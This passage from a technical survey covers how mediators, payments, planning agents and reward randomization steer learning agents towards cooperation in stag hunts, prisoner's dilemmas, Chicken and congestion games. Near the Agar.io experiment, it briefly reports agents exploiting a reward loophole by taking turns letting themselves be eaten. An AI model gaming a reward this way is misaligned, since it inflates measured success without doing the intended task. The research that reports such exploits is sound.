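Such learners seem to be working against the mediator, and a designer is unlikely to meet them by accident. Suppose instead that both agents in the running example use multiplicative weights with a step size of 1/√t in round t, which satisfies the regret assumption, and that the mediator offers insurance of 8 points. The agents begin by choosing at random, but hunting pays 1 point more than foraging in every round, so they soon almost stop foraging. Adding up the probabilities shows that each agent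 hunts alone about 89 times on average, even if the game goes on forever. The insurance therefore pays each agent about 700 points in total.

A fixed budget would usually be enough for these learners. But the impossibility result means that the mediator can't assume this if it knows only that the agents' regret is small.

### A stag hunt in which the mediator can't see who would have hunted

The insurance depends on the mediator seeing that one agent hunted and the other didn't. In a game with several moves, the mediator may see only the moves the players made, not what they would have done if the game had gone differently. Zhang and colleagues prove, using a stag hunt with n players as a counterexample, that in that case no constant limit on the payment per round is enough for all games.

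Each player chooses Hunt or Forage without knowing which of two situations it is in:

- **Alone.** Chance selects one player, and only that player moves. It gets 1/2 if it forages and nothing if it hunts. The others get nothing.
- **In the group.** Chance selects a player to go first, and the others follow in a fixed order. As soon as somebody forages, the game ends and everyone gets nothing. If all of them hunt, each gets 1.

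Chance picks each player to move alone with probability 1/(n + 1) and picks the group hunt with the same probability, so each player gets 1/(n + 1) on average if everyone hunts. A player that forages gets half as much, and one that hunts while somebody else forages gets nothing. Everyone hunting and everyone foraging are both equilibria.

Suppose everyone forages and the mediator wants to persuade one player to hunt. It must add at least 1/2 × 1/(n + 1) to that player's average payoff from hunting, and it can do so in only two places.

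The mediator can pay the player for hunting when the player moves alone. A payment of 1/2 would be enough, but the mediator can't tell from this situation whether the others are hunters. It would have to make the same payment just as often after everyone had learned to hunt, so the average payment would never go to zero.

The mediator can also pay the player for hunting first in the group when the next player forages. This payment works like insurance, because the mediator never has to make it once everyone hunts. But the player goes first in a group hunt with a probability of only 1/(n(n + 1)), so the payment has to be at least n/2. If the player isn't first, somebody else has already foraged and ended the game, and the mediator never finds out whether the player would have hunted.

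With 100 players, the mediator would need to promise 50 for a hunt that pays each player 1. Any limit P on the payment is too low for a game with at least 4P players, because the insurance can then supply at most half the incentive a player needs. The rest has to come from payments that continue after everyone hunts. Zhang and colleagues complete the proof with players that all forage whenever that is an equilibrium of the game with payments, and otherwise play some other equilibrium. These players have no regret, yet the mediator either keeps paying them or fails to get them to hunt.

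The difficulty comes from what the mediator can't see, not from the number of players alone. If the mediator observes every player's full strategy, including what the player would have done in situations that never arose, a constant limit on payments is enough again. The average payment and the distance from the target shrink in proportion to 1/T^(1/4), as they do in games where each player chooses only once.

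### What larger promises restore

The mediator can still steer the players when it sees only their moves, if the largest payment it may promise grows with the number of rounds. Zhang and colleagues propose paying every player a small amount α if all of them follow the target equilibrium throughout the round. If anyone deviates, each player whose own observed moves all followed the target receives a much larger amount P.

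If regret grows like √T, P grows with the eighth root of T. The average payment shrinks at the same rate, because the players trigger the large payments less and less often. The proof is harder than before because, under these payments, following the target isn't always a player's best choice. The incentive to follow it depends partly on whether the others already do.

The two-player version of the game above can end in ten ways, so the theorem's guarantee applies only from about 655 million rounds onwards. At that point, the mediator has to promise payments of 80 in a game where nobody can earn more than 1, and the bound on the average payment is 2. Reducing this bound tenfold would take 100 million times as many rounds.

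Zhang and colleagues did not try to find the best constants, and their experiments went much better than these figures suggest. They kept P fixed and adjusted α according to how far the players still were from the target. The players used CFR+, a no-regret method for games with hidden information, in a three-player poker game, a smuggling game, a small version of Battleship and a game about competing drivers. In most cases, a limit of 8 or less brought the players exactly to the target in a finite number of rounds, and larger payments got them there faster. None of these games was built to hide the players' choices the way the many-player stag hunt does, so the results don't contradict the impossibility proof.

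They also tested a two-player stag hunt with several moves. Without payments, multiplicative-weights learners reached the better equilibrium from only one of four starting points, which was already close to it. Payments that vanished on average steered the learners towards the better equilibrium.

### What the mediator has to know

To use these methods, the mediator needs to know the game's payoffs, the target equilibrium and a bound on the players' regret. It also needs to know the number of rounds, which it uses to set the bonus.

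In the stag hunt, the payoff for hunting alone matters most. If the mediator thinks this payoff is −2 when it is −6, it may offer insurance of 4, expecting this to make hunting the better choice whatever the other agent does. The threshold then falls only to 0.75, and two agents that start by choosing at random will still learn to forage. Offering too much insurance is safer than offering too little, since the excess costs more during learning but nothing once both agents hunt. A mediator that uses only insurance needs the bound on regret to predict how much it will spend, but not to set the payment.

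Monderer and Tennenholtz give an example in which the mediator's ignorance makes the task impossible. One player knows which of two games it is playing, but the mediator doesn't, so it has to offer the same payments in both. In the first game, the payment for one action must exceed the payment for the other by at least 7. In the second, the payment for the other action must be at least 1 higher. No set of payments can meet both conditions, however much the mediator spends.

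The target must also be an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, unless the mediator can recommend actions as well as pay players. Zhang and colleagues show that, without recommendations, payments that vanish on average can't always steer players to a randomised equilibrium. The stag hunt meets this condition because everyone always hunts stag in the target equilibrium.

If the mediator knows the payoffs but not which equilibrium is best, it can look for the best one while it steers, provided it can recommend actions and observe the agents' full strategies. The guarantees then improve more slowly, with the sixth root of T. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that a mediator that doesn't know the payoffs can estimate them from how the agents respond to payments.

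## Learning the payments and then withdrawing them

In larger games, a designer may not know the payoffs or the agents well enough to choose the payments by hand. Another learner can look for suitable payments by observing how they change the agents' behaviour. In the stag hunt, the designer can switch the payments off once both agents hunt stag reliably enough.

### A planning agent that looks one step ahead

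*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) adds a planning agent to the game. The planning agent observes the players' actions and gives each player an extra reward or a punishment to maximise V, the sum of the players' rewards from the original game.

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't suit this task, because the payments aren't counted in V and affect it only later, through what the players learn. Baumann and colleagues therefore have the planning agent predict each player's next learning step.

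Let θ_i be the parameters of player i's policy and θ_p those of the payment rule. Player i expects a reward of V_i from the game and V_i^p from the planning agent. If it follows the slope of its total reward, its next step is

Δθ_i = η_i ∇_i(V_i + V_i^p),

where η_i is the step size and ∇_i is the slope with respect to θ_i. If the steps are small, the players' total reward after everyone has taken one is approximately

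V(θ + Δθ) ≈ V(θ) + Σᵢ Δθ_i · ∇_i V.

The payment rule affects the right side only through η_i ∇_i V_i^p, the part of each step that comes from the payments. Taking the slope with respect to θ_p therefore gives the planning agent's own update:

Δθ_p = η_p Σᵢ η_i (∇_p ∇_i V_i^p) · ∇_i V.

Each term multiplies the effect of a change in the payments on player i's next step by the effect of that step on the total reward. Suppose the planning agent controls only a bonus for hunting. A larger bonus always makes the players hunt more, so the planning agent raises the bonus when more hunting would increase the total reward and lowers it when more hunting would reduce the total.

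The planning agent needs the players' parameters to calculate this update exactly. Baumann and colleagues suggest it could estimate them from the players' actions, but leave this for future work.

The test used a stag hunt with h = 3, c = 2, m = 1 and g = 0. Both players started by hunting a quarter of the time and played 4,000 rounds. The planning agent could add or subtract up to 3 per player, and its objective included a small penalty for large payments. The table shows averages over ten runs.

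| Planning agent | Probability that both hunt at the end | Average size of added rewards per round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004% | 0 |
| Unrestricted | 99.1% | 0.45 |
| May only redistribute rewards | 69.2% | 0.19 |
| Estimates V from samples | 96.0% | 4.89 |

The hunting threshold p* in this game is one half, so the safe equilibrium is not risk-dominant. Without a planning agent, the players fail because they start at 0.25, below the threshold. At 0.25, hunting yields 0.5 less than foraging, so a bonus slightly above 0.5 reverses the direction of learning. In the running example, the same starting point would require a bonus of more than 5.

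This stag hunt is also easy for the planning agent. If the players hunt with probabilities x and y, their expected total reward is 2 + 4xy, which never falls when either player hunts more. In the running example, the total is 2 − 7x − 7y + 16xy, so if one player hunts less than 7/16 of the time, the total falls when the other hunts more. If both players started with a hunting probability of 0.25, the planning agent would learn to reward foraging and steer them to the safe equilibrium.

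An agent with a prosocial weight of 0.5 has the same threshold of 7/16, because it also judges hunting by its effect on the total reward. A designer could avoid the problem by having the planning agent maximise xy, the probability that both agents hunt, instead of the total reward.

The result for redistribution has a standard deviation of 45.3 percentage points. Seven runs near 99% and three near zero would produce this mean and standard deviation, so each run probably either succeeded almost completely or failed. Baumann and colleagues suggest that the best intervention in a stag hunt is to make joint hunting more attractive and joint foraging less attractive, which redistribution can't do for both players at once.

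Redistribution could still have solved this game in principle. The planning agent could transfer up to 3, and if a forager had to give slightly more than 1 to a partner that hunts alone, hunting would be the better choice whatever the partner did. But in some runs the transfers may have grown too slowly to stop the players drifting towards foraging. The slope of the total reward with respect to one player's probability of hunting is 4 times the other player's probability of hunting, so the planning agent's learning signal weakens as the players drift.

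When the planning agent had to estimate V from samples, it paid about ten times as much but still got the players to hunt together 96% of the time. With V estimated the same way, mutual cooperation reached only 61.3% in a prisoner's dilemma and 52.2% in Chicken, a game in which each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates, but mutual defection is the worst outcome for both. Baumann and colleagues think imperfect payments can still work in the stag hunt because joint hunting is already an equilibrium.

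In the prisoner's dilemma, the planning agent first rewarded cooperation, which required little payment while cooperation was rare. Once the players mostly cooperated, punishing defection required less payment, so the planning agent stopped rewarding mutual cooperation and the payments shrank towards zero. The method also worked in a prisoner's dilemma with ten players.

The method did less well in a game with many moves. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, tested it in the Coin Game, where two agents collect red and blue coins on a three-by-three grid. An agent earns 1 for each coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. If both agents pick up coins regardless of colour, they earn nothing on average.

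In five runs of 250,000 episodes, the agents earned more than this in total, but in some runs only slightly more. One agent sometimes did much better than the other, and in one run an agent ended up well below zero. Baumann describes the training as brittle, even though the planning agent had access to the players' exact value functions.

### Steering agents whose learning rule is uncertain

A planning agent that looks ahead has to know how the players learn. Huang and colleagues consider a mediator that knows the game but has only a list of possible learning rules, one of which is correct. It can simulate every rule on the list as often as it likes, but it has only one chance to steer the real players.

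They assume that the agents are Markovian, meaning that each agent's next policy depends only on the current policies and rewards, including the mediator's payments. Many policy-gradient methods fit this description. The no-regret learners that Zhang and colleagues studied may not, since they can respond to the whole history of play.

The mediator looks for a payment strategy that maximises

β × (quality of the final outcome) − (total payments),

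averaged over the possible learning rules. The weight β sets how much the outcome matters compared with the cost. The payments can depend on everything the agents have done so far, because their past responses show which rule they are probably using.

Because total payments are capped, a large enough β makes the penalty for missing the target greater than any possible saving. Huang and colleagues use this to prove that the best strategy gets close to the target under every rule on the list, provided that some strategy can get even closer under all of them. They also prove that no other strategy can lower the cost or improve the outcome under one rule without doing worse somewhere else.

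For some learners, a suitable strategy always exists. The natural policy gradient multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's advantage over the agent's average reward. In a two-action game, this changes the log-odds of hunting in proportion to the reward for hunting minus the reward for foraging. The mediator can therefore choose payments that make this difference proportional to the remaining distance from the target, so each step closes part of the gap. This works from any starting point where both actions have nonzero probability, if the mediator has enough time and can make large enough payments.

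Huang and colleagues tested the approach in a stag hunt with h = 5, c = 4, m = 2 and g = 0, where p* is 2/3. The agents' learning rate varied randomly from step to step around an average of either 0.7 or 1.0, and the mediator didn't know which. They trained one payment strategy for each average rate and a third that used the mediator's current belief about the average. They then steered agents from 25 starting points for 500 steps.

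| Payment strategy | Slow agents (0.7): success | Slow agents: total paid | Fast agents (1.0): success | Fast agents: total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to slow agents | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Tuned to fast agents | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Infers the speed | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

Payments designed for slow learners also worked on fast ones, though they cost about 2.6 more than necessary, while payments designed for fast learners usually failed on slow ones. Even the highest cost in the table is less than the 12 that a pair gains by hunting together for two rounds instead of foraging. A designer who is unsure how fast the agents learn should therefore assume they are slow.

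A run succeeded only if the agents' expected total reward ended within 0.01 of the maximum of 10, which required each agent to hunt more than 99.9% of the time. Some of the failed runs may therefore have come close.

Inferring the speed was also easier in this test than it usually would be, because the mediator saw a noisy sample of the learning rate at every step. After 20 samples, a mediator that chose the more likely speed would be wrong only about 1% of the time, so wrong guesses probably don't explain most of the 13% of failures with slow agents. Huang and colleagues report that training this strategy was unstable, which seems a more likely cause.

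When the list of possible rules is long, the mediator can use the first steps to make the payments that reveal the most about the agents, and then steer them as if the most likely rule were correct. Huang and colleagues tried this on ten agents, some of which learned more slowly when payments exceeded a certain level. Each agent could be one of three types, which gave 59,049 combinations. The mediator identified the types almost perfectly within 30 steps when it chose informative payments, but needed more than 300 when it chose payments at random.

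In *Learning and steering game dynamics towards desirable outcomes*, Canyakmaz, Sakos and colleagues (2024) fit polynomial equations to the agents' behaviour instead of using a list of rules. They make small random payments and record how the agents' action probabilities change. Many equations would fit only a handful of observations, so the researchers narrow the choice by requiring that probabilities stay between 0 and 1 and that agents move towards actions with higher rewards.

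The mediator then uses the fitted equations to plan a sequence of payments that brings the agents close to the target at low cost. It makes only the first payment, observes the agents again and recalculates the rest, so it can correct errors in its predictions as it goes. Engineers call this model predictive control.

In a stag hunt with h = 4, c = m = 3 and g = 1, where p* is again 2/3, four observations were enough. From 100 starting points, the agents' hunting probabilities ended, on average, about 0.0002 from the target of 1. Two other ways of fitting the equations left average errors of 0.66 and 0.78.

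The agents in this test followed the continuous-time version of the natural policy gradient, whose equations are polynomials, so the method could recover them almost exactly. The mediator also had a generous budget, since it could add up to 2 to an agent's payoff for hunting, which equals the loss from hunting alone in this game. In the running example that loss is 7, and a bonus of 2 would move the agents towards hunting only if they already hunted more than 62.5% of the time.

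Canyakmaz and colleagues also tried 50 randomly chosen payoff matrices, and the average error rose to 0.18. The average would be the same if nine of the 50 pairs had ended up foraging and the rest had reached the target. If the researchers kept the limit on payments at 2, that limit could explain such failures, because no strategy could then have steered agents to the target from some starting points in the riskier games.

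Huang and colleagues compared the two approaches on their ten agents and got much closer to the target with informative payments than with random ones. But they had to replace most of Canyakmaz and colleagues' method to make it run in that setting, so the comparison mainly shows that choosing the early payments carefully helps.

### Training in altered games and returning to the original

A designer who can restart training doesn't have to steer a particular pair of agents. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, use a simpler procedure:

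1. Draw a number of random reward functions for the game.
2. Train a separate pair of agents on each one.
3. Let every pair play the original game and keep the pair that earns the most.
4. Continue training that pair with the original rewards.

They first prove a limit on what ordinary policy-gradient learners can achieve by restarting in the original game. Suppose an agent gains ε times as much by joining a hunting partner as it loses by hunting alone. The threshold p* is then 1/(1 + ε). At least one agent has to start above it for the pair to have any chance of hunting together, so with uniformly random starting points the probability of success is at most

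1 − 1/(1 + ε)².

In the running example ε is 1/7 and the bound is 15/64, or 23%. The true figure is much lower for agents that take small, equal steps in their hunting probabilities. Let u and v be the amounts by which these probabilities exceed 7/8. Then u changes in proportion to v, and v in proportion to u, so u + v keeps its sign and grows in size. The pair therefore learns to hunt only if the starting probabilities add up to more than 7/4, which happens in 1/32 of cases, or about 3%.

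Tang and colleagues then replace the four payoffs with random numbers between −1 and 1. They state that after training in N such games, the probability that at least one pair has learned to hunt together is at least 1 − 0.6^N. This bound is slightly too high. In a quarter of the random games, hunting is the better choice whatever the partner does, and all pairs learn to hunt. Another quarter have two equilibria like those of the stag hunt, and pairs learn to hunt together from half of the starting points on average. The success rate per game is therefore 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, so the probability after N games is 1 − 0.625^N.

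The proof fails in games like Chicken, where both agents may start by moving towards Hunt but don't both end up there. The correction makes little difference in practice, lowering the probability of success after ten games from 99.4% to 99.1%.

The success rate doesn't depend on the original payoffs, because the agents never encounter them in the first stage of training. Reaching a 99% chance of success takes about ten altered games. With ordinary restarts, it takes about 145 attempts in the running example, where hunting alone yields −6, and about 24,000 if hunting alone yields −100.

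Longer games have too many possible reward functions to draw from at random, so Tang and colleagues keep the same rewarded events and randomise only how much each is worth. One of their games, Monster-Hunt, is adapted from the grid game of Peysakhovich and Lerer. A monster replaces the stag, and an agent that meets it alone loses 2. Apples worth 2 replace the plants.

The method found strategies that earned clearly higher rewards than those found by six alternatives, including a shared team reward and two methods that encourage exploration. Some of the best pairs of agents had first trained with apples worth nothing and no penalty for meeting the monster alone. They learned to stand together in one place and wait for the monster. After further training with the original rewards, they met up first and then went after it together, which was faster. No single set of altered rewards worked best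 every time, so trying several was useful.

In Escalation, two agents earn 1 each whenever they step onto a lit square together, and the light then moves to a neighbouring square. If one agent leaves, the other loses 0.9 for every step they have taken together, so cooperation becomes riskier the longer it lasts. Removing this penalty during training was enough to produce the best strategy, and the agents needed no further training in the original game.

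Tang and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the online game Agar.io, in which cells grow by eating smaller ones. Two learning agents can surround prey together, but the larger agent can also eat its partner. Under the standard rules, their method earned an average reward of 4.3, compared with 3.8 for the best alternative. When the penalty for losing mass was removed, it earned 8.9, compared with 3.3.

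Some of that larger gain came from a loophole. An agent earned reward by eating part of its partner, while the partner lost no reward, so the agents took turns letting themselves be eaten. This raised both agents' rewards, but a gain made this way is weaker evidence that the method helps agents overcome the risk of hunting together.

### When the payments can stop

Continuing to train the agents with the original rewards tests whether they still need the altered ones. In the stag hunt, withdrawing the payments returns each agent's hunting threshold to its original value, so the payments can be safely withdrawn once each agent hunts more often than the other's original threshold.

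In the running example, both agents therefore need to hunt more than 7/8 of the time, and this must include any random actions they take while exploring. An agent that has learned to hunt but picks an action at random with probability e forages half of those times, so it hunts with probability 1 − e/2. The condition for withdrawing the payments is

1 − e/2 > p*, or e < 2(1 − p*).

With p* = 7/8, exploration has to be below 25%. The limit is about 17% if hunting alone yields −10, and 50% if it yields −2. Wang and colleagues' agents started with 30% exploration, and in the running example it would be too early to withdraw the payments at that rate.

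Once both agents hunt slightly more than 7/8 of the time, the mediator can withdraw the insurance without reversing what they have learned, even though it is still making payments. When both hunt exactly 7/8 of the time, insurance of 7 costs it about 0.77 per agent per round.

A bonus can shrink gradually, as long as it stays above 7 − 8p, where p is the partner's current probability of hunting. This threshold is 3 when the partner hunts half the time, 1 when it hunts three quarters of the time, and zero at 7/8. A bonus only slightly above the threshold makes learning slow and can increase the total paid. The table shows approximate figures for two agents that start by choosing at random and follow the natural policy gradient with a step size of 0.01. The mediator pays a constant bonus for hunting until both agents hunt with probability 7/8.

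| Bonus for hunting | Rounds until both reach 7/8 | Total paid to each agent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Never | No limit |
| 4 | 83 | 220 |
| 7 | 35 | 170 |
| 14 | 15 | 150 |

The mediator spends less in total on larger bonuses here because the agents need them for a much shorter time. After a bonus of 7, the agents take about 170 rounds of hunting together to gain as much as the mediator spent.

Baumann and colleagues tested withdrawal directly by switching off the planning agent after 4,000 rounds and letting the players continue for another 4,000.

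| Game | Mutual cooperation without the planning agent | With the planning agent | After switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |

In the stag hunt, the players cooperated slightly more after the payments stopped. Each hunted stag more than 99% of the time, well above the 50% needed to sustain cooperation. The experiment therefore confirms that cooperation can outlast the payments, but it doesn't show how early the designer could have withdrawn them, or whether cooperation would survive in a riskier game with more exploration.

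Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in the other two games, so the players started to defect once the payments stopped. The figure for Chicken has a standard deviation of 29.4 percentage points, which suggests that stopping the payments had affected some runs much more than others after 4,000 rounds. The figure would probably have fallen further with more training.

The result for the stag hunt is consistent with the proof by Zhang and colleagues that no fixed budget can steer every no-regret learner, because the proof covers learners that can jump back to the worse equilibrium as soon as the payments no longer rule it out. The players that Baumann and colleagues trained adjust their probabilities in small steps that follow their own rewards. Once both players are above the threshold, every such step makes them hunt more, so they would have to act against their own rewards to return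 to foraging.

Other changes can still push the agents below the threshold. If the designer replaces one agent with an untrained one that hunts half the time, the other will do better by foraging, and the designer may have to steer the pair again. A designer who expects such changes, or who doesn't know how the agents learn, can leave the insurance in place, since it costs nothing while both agents hunt.

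## What the same rewards do in games that are not stag hunts

In the stag hunt, an agent that learns to hunt gives its partner a reason to hunt too, and both agents prefer the outcome they reach. Changing a single payoff can make either of these untrue. The same added reward may then leave the agent that receives it worse off, or move the pair to an outcome that only one of them prefers.

### One prosocial agent in a prisoner's dilemma

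*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the one Babes and colleagues studied. In the stag hunt notation, with cooperation in place of hunting, the payoffs are h = 3, g = 0, c = 4 and m = 1.

An agent that cooperates instead of defecting lowers its own reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, whatever the partner does. An agent with prosocial weight α therefore cooperates if 3α > 1 − α, or α > 1/4. Willis and colleagues find the same boundary for agents that exchange rewards, where cooperation becomes dominant once each agent keeps less than three quarters of its own reward.

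Suppose one agent has α = 0.5 and its partner is selfish. The prosocial agent always cooperates and the partner always defects. The total reward rises from 2 to 4, but the prosocial agent's own reward falls from 1 to 0.

In the stag hunt, a prosocial agent needs a partner that adapts, but in the prisoner's dilemma it does worse when its partner adapts. It averages 1.5 per round while the partner still chooses at random, and gets 0 once the partner has learned to defect.

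Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest using conditionally cooperative agents in such games. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes and extends one such method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat. The agent learns a cooperative policy and a punishment policy, and switches to punishment when its partner stops cooperating.

Against a partner that always defects, such an agent loses 1 in the first round and nothing after that. It also gives a selfish partner a reason to cooperate. If one defection ends cooperation permanently, a partner that defects gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in every later round, so it does at least as well by cooperating if its discount factor is at least 1/3.

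### When a team reward creates a stag hunt

A designer who controls both agents can give each the average of their two rewards. Each then gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if only one does and 1 if neither does. Cooperating is better whatever the partner does, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium.

Now suppose a lone cooperator gets −4 instead of 0. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, since defecting still pays more against either action. But the average reward when only one agent cooperates is now 0:

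| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 0 | 1 |

Each agent gets 1 when both defect, and this falls to 0 if one of them switches to cooperating. The team reward has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, with a good equilibrium and a bad one. It isn't a generalized stag hunt by Peysakhovich and Lerer's definition, because an agent now does worse defecting alone than when both defect. As in the stag hunt, a team reward removes the bad equilibrium only if c + g is greater than 2m.

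This stag hunt is easier than the running example. An agent prefers to cooperate if its partner cooperates at least a quarter of the time, so two learners that start by choosing at random will move towards cooperation. With a team reward, this threshold is never above one half in a symmetric two-player game where mutual cooperation has a higher reward than mutual defection. The team reward for a mismatch is the same whichever agent cooperates, so the equilibrium with the higher reward always has the larger basin.

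The table lists the equilibria in which nobody randomises, with the rewards from the original game. Chicken has the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues use.

| Game | Both selfish | First agent has α = 0.5 | Both have α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, g = 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, g = −4 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 or 1, 1 |
| Chicken (h = 3, g = 1, c = 4, m = 0) | 4, 1 or 1, 4 | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |
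| Stag hunt (running example) | 2, 2 or 1, 1 | 2, 2 or 1, 1 | 2, 2 or 1, 1 |

When g = −4, the partner can't exploit the prosocial agent in equilibrium. If the agent cooperated with a defector, it would lose 5 and the partner would gain only 3, so an agent that counts both rewards equally defects too.

The change in g also matters for MATE, the method in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. Altmann and colleagues calculate that the token must be worth at least the larger of m − g and (c − h)/3 for cooperation to be worthwhile. This minimum is 1 in the first prisoner's dilemma and 5 in the second. They point out that researchers have used a value of 1 for several methods without checking whether it suits the game.

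A prosocial weight doesn't need adjusting if all the payoffs double, but it may if only one payoff changes. For example, with g = −4, α must exceed 5/8 instead of 1/4 for an agent to cooperate when its partner defects.

### When the agents want different equilibria

In Chicken, each agent prefers the equilibrium in which it alone defects. If the designer makes only one agent prosocial, that agent always cooperates, and its preferred equilibrium disappears. It gets a payoff of 1, while its selfish partner gets 4.

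The conflict is easier to see in Bach or Stravinsky, where two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. In the symmetric version that Stastny and colleagues use, the first agent gets 3 and the second gets 2 if both choose Bach. The rewards swap if both choose Stravinsky, and both agents get 0 if they choose differently. *VS-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for AI models that process images and text, includes a similar game in which two players meet on a red or a blue square.

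A mediator could use temporary payments to lead the agents to either concert. It could then stop paying, as in the stag hunt, because both outcomes are equilibria. But if it chose Bach, the second agent would keep getting 2 instead of 3 after the payments ended.

A team reward makes both concerts worth 2.5 to each agent, which removes the conflict but gives the agents no reason to choose one concert over the other. If only the second agent has α = 0.5, the outcome shifts towards Bach, which its partner prefers. A selfish second agent chooses Bach only if the first does so at least 60% of the time, and setting α = 0.5 lowers this threshold to 50%. For two learners that take small, equal steps from uniformly random starting probabilities, the share of starting points that lead to Bach rises from 50% to about 60%.

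Agents that can both see the same coin toss have a fair solution: they can let it choose the concert, which gives each an average of 2.5. Stastny and colleagues show that any measure of welfare that treats the two agents alike would recommend this. In their asymmetric version, such measures disagree:

| Outcome | First agent | Second agent | Total | Lower of the two | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
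| Both choose Bach | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| A fair coin decides | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Bach gives the highest total, Stravinsky is best for the agent that gets less, and the coin gives the highest product. A designer who uses a team reward has therefore chosen Bach as the target, perhaps without noticing. The second agent prefers Bach once its prosocial weight exceeds 1/3, even though it would get twice as much from Stravinsky. Aversion to unequal rewards has the opposite effect, so the first agent prefers Stravinsky if it dislikes being ahead with a weight μ above 2/3.

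The disagreement is most harmful when different developers train the agents separately. If one agent has learned to insist on the highest total and the other on equality, they go to different concerts and get nothing. Conditional cooperation can prolong the failure, because each agent may treat the other's attempt at a fair outcome as a defection and punish it.

Stastny and colleagues found that learning methods designed to produce cooperation often failed in asymmetric games of this kind. Agents cooperated significantly more when they could switch between several ideas of fairness depending on how their partner behaved. But a partner can exploit an agent that accepts many outcomes by insisting on the one that gives the partner the highest reward.

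Agents in a stag hunt can also disagree about which equilibrium is better. Suppose the second agent in the running example gets 2.5 instead of 1 when both forage. Hunting together and foraging together are still equilibria, but the second agent now prefers foraging together. Moving the pair from there to the joint hunt raises the first agent's reward from 1 to 2 and lowers the second's from 2.5 to 2.

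The total still rises by 0.5, so the first agent could compensate the second. If it transfers 0.75 whenever both hunt, they get 1.25 and 2.75, and both do better than by foraging. The transfer has to continue for as long as they hunt. If the second agent got more than 3 from joint foraging, no transfer could make both agents prefer to hunt.

Sharing rewards can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which players prefer different equilibria. Willis and colleagues describe a three-player game in which defecting gives each player at least as much reward as cooperating, but the total reward is highest when exactly one player defects. If each player keeps 60% of its reward and splits the rest between the others, every outcome with a single defector becomes an equilibrium. The defector gets 3 and the cooperators get 2 each, so each player prefers to be the defector.

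### How altruism can create a bad equilibrium

The prosocial weight can also do harm when both agents have the same weight and agree on which outcome is best. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, give an example in which players choose between a cheap facility and an expensive one, and everyone who uses a facility shares its cost equally. Suppose there are two players and the facilities cost 1 and 3. The table shows what one player pays:

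| | Partner chooses cheap | Partner chooses expensive |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap** | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Expensive** | 3 | 1.5 |

Selfish players both choose the cheap facility, because it costs each of them less whatever the other does. Together they pay 1.

If both players instead have α = 0.5 and start at the expensive facility, a player that leaves saves 0.5, but its partner's cost rises from 1.5 to 3. Leaving would raise the average cost from 1.5 to 2, so neither player leaves. The prosocial weight has made staying at the expensive facility an equilibrium, which it is not for selfish players, and both players keep paying three times as much as they need to.

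Peysakhovich and Lerer's theorem rules this out in the stag hunt, because an agent that starts hunting alone never lowers its partner's reward. Here, the first player to switch to the better option lowers its partner's reward.

This would be true however much the expensive facility cost. If it cost 1,000, a player that left alone would raise the total cost from 1,000 to 1,001, so two players with a team reward could stay there and pay 500 each. But learners would rarely end up there. If the expensive facility costs D, a player with α = 0.5 prefers the cheap one whenever its partner chooses it with a probability above 1/(D + 1). This threshold is 25% when D is 3 and about 0.1% when D is 1,000.

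Researchers measure the worst case by the price of anarchy, the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2010), in *The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games*, studied it in games where players choose resources, such as roads, that become slower as more players use them. If each delay rises linearly with the number of users, and α is the weight on the sum of the other players' costs, the bound is

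- (5 − α)/(2 − α) for α up to 1/2, and
- (2 − α)/(1 − α) for α from 1/2 to 1,

as Bilò (2013) restates it in *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context*. The worst equilibrium can therefore cost 2.5 times the minimum with selfish players and 3 times with a weight of one half, and there is no limit as α approaches 1.

The next table compares these games with two others. In symmetric load balancing, each player chooses one machine from the same set, and each machine slows down linearly as more players use it. The last column covers a game in which two players share the cost of facilities. Chen and colleagues define altruism as a weight on the total cost, so the table converts their bounds to the prosocial weight.

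| α | Linear congestion games | Symmetric load balancing | Cost sharing, two players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 2.71 | 1.20 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 1.00 | No limit |
| 0.75 | 5.00 | 1.50 | No limit |

In symmetric load balancing, altruism helps up to a weight of 0.7. At a weight of 0.5, every equilibrium in which nobody randomises has the lowest possible cost. Altruism also helps when there are so many players that no single one noticeably affects the others, as Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014) show in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*.

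They say the harm in the other games arises because one player's switch can affect many others. A player that cares about those others stays in some outcomes that it would otherwise leave, so more outcomes are stable. This can make the worst equilibrium worse and the best one better. In linear congestion games, their upper bound on the ratio of the best equilibrium's cost to the minimum cost falls from 2 with selfish players to 1 at α = 0.5.

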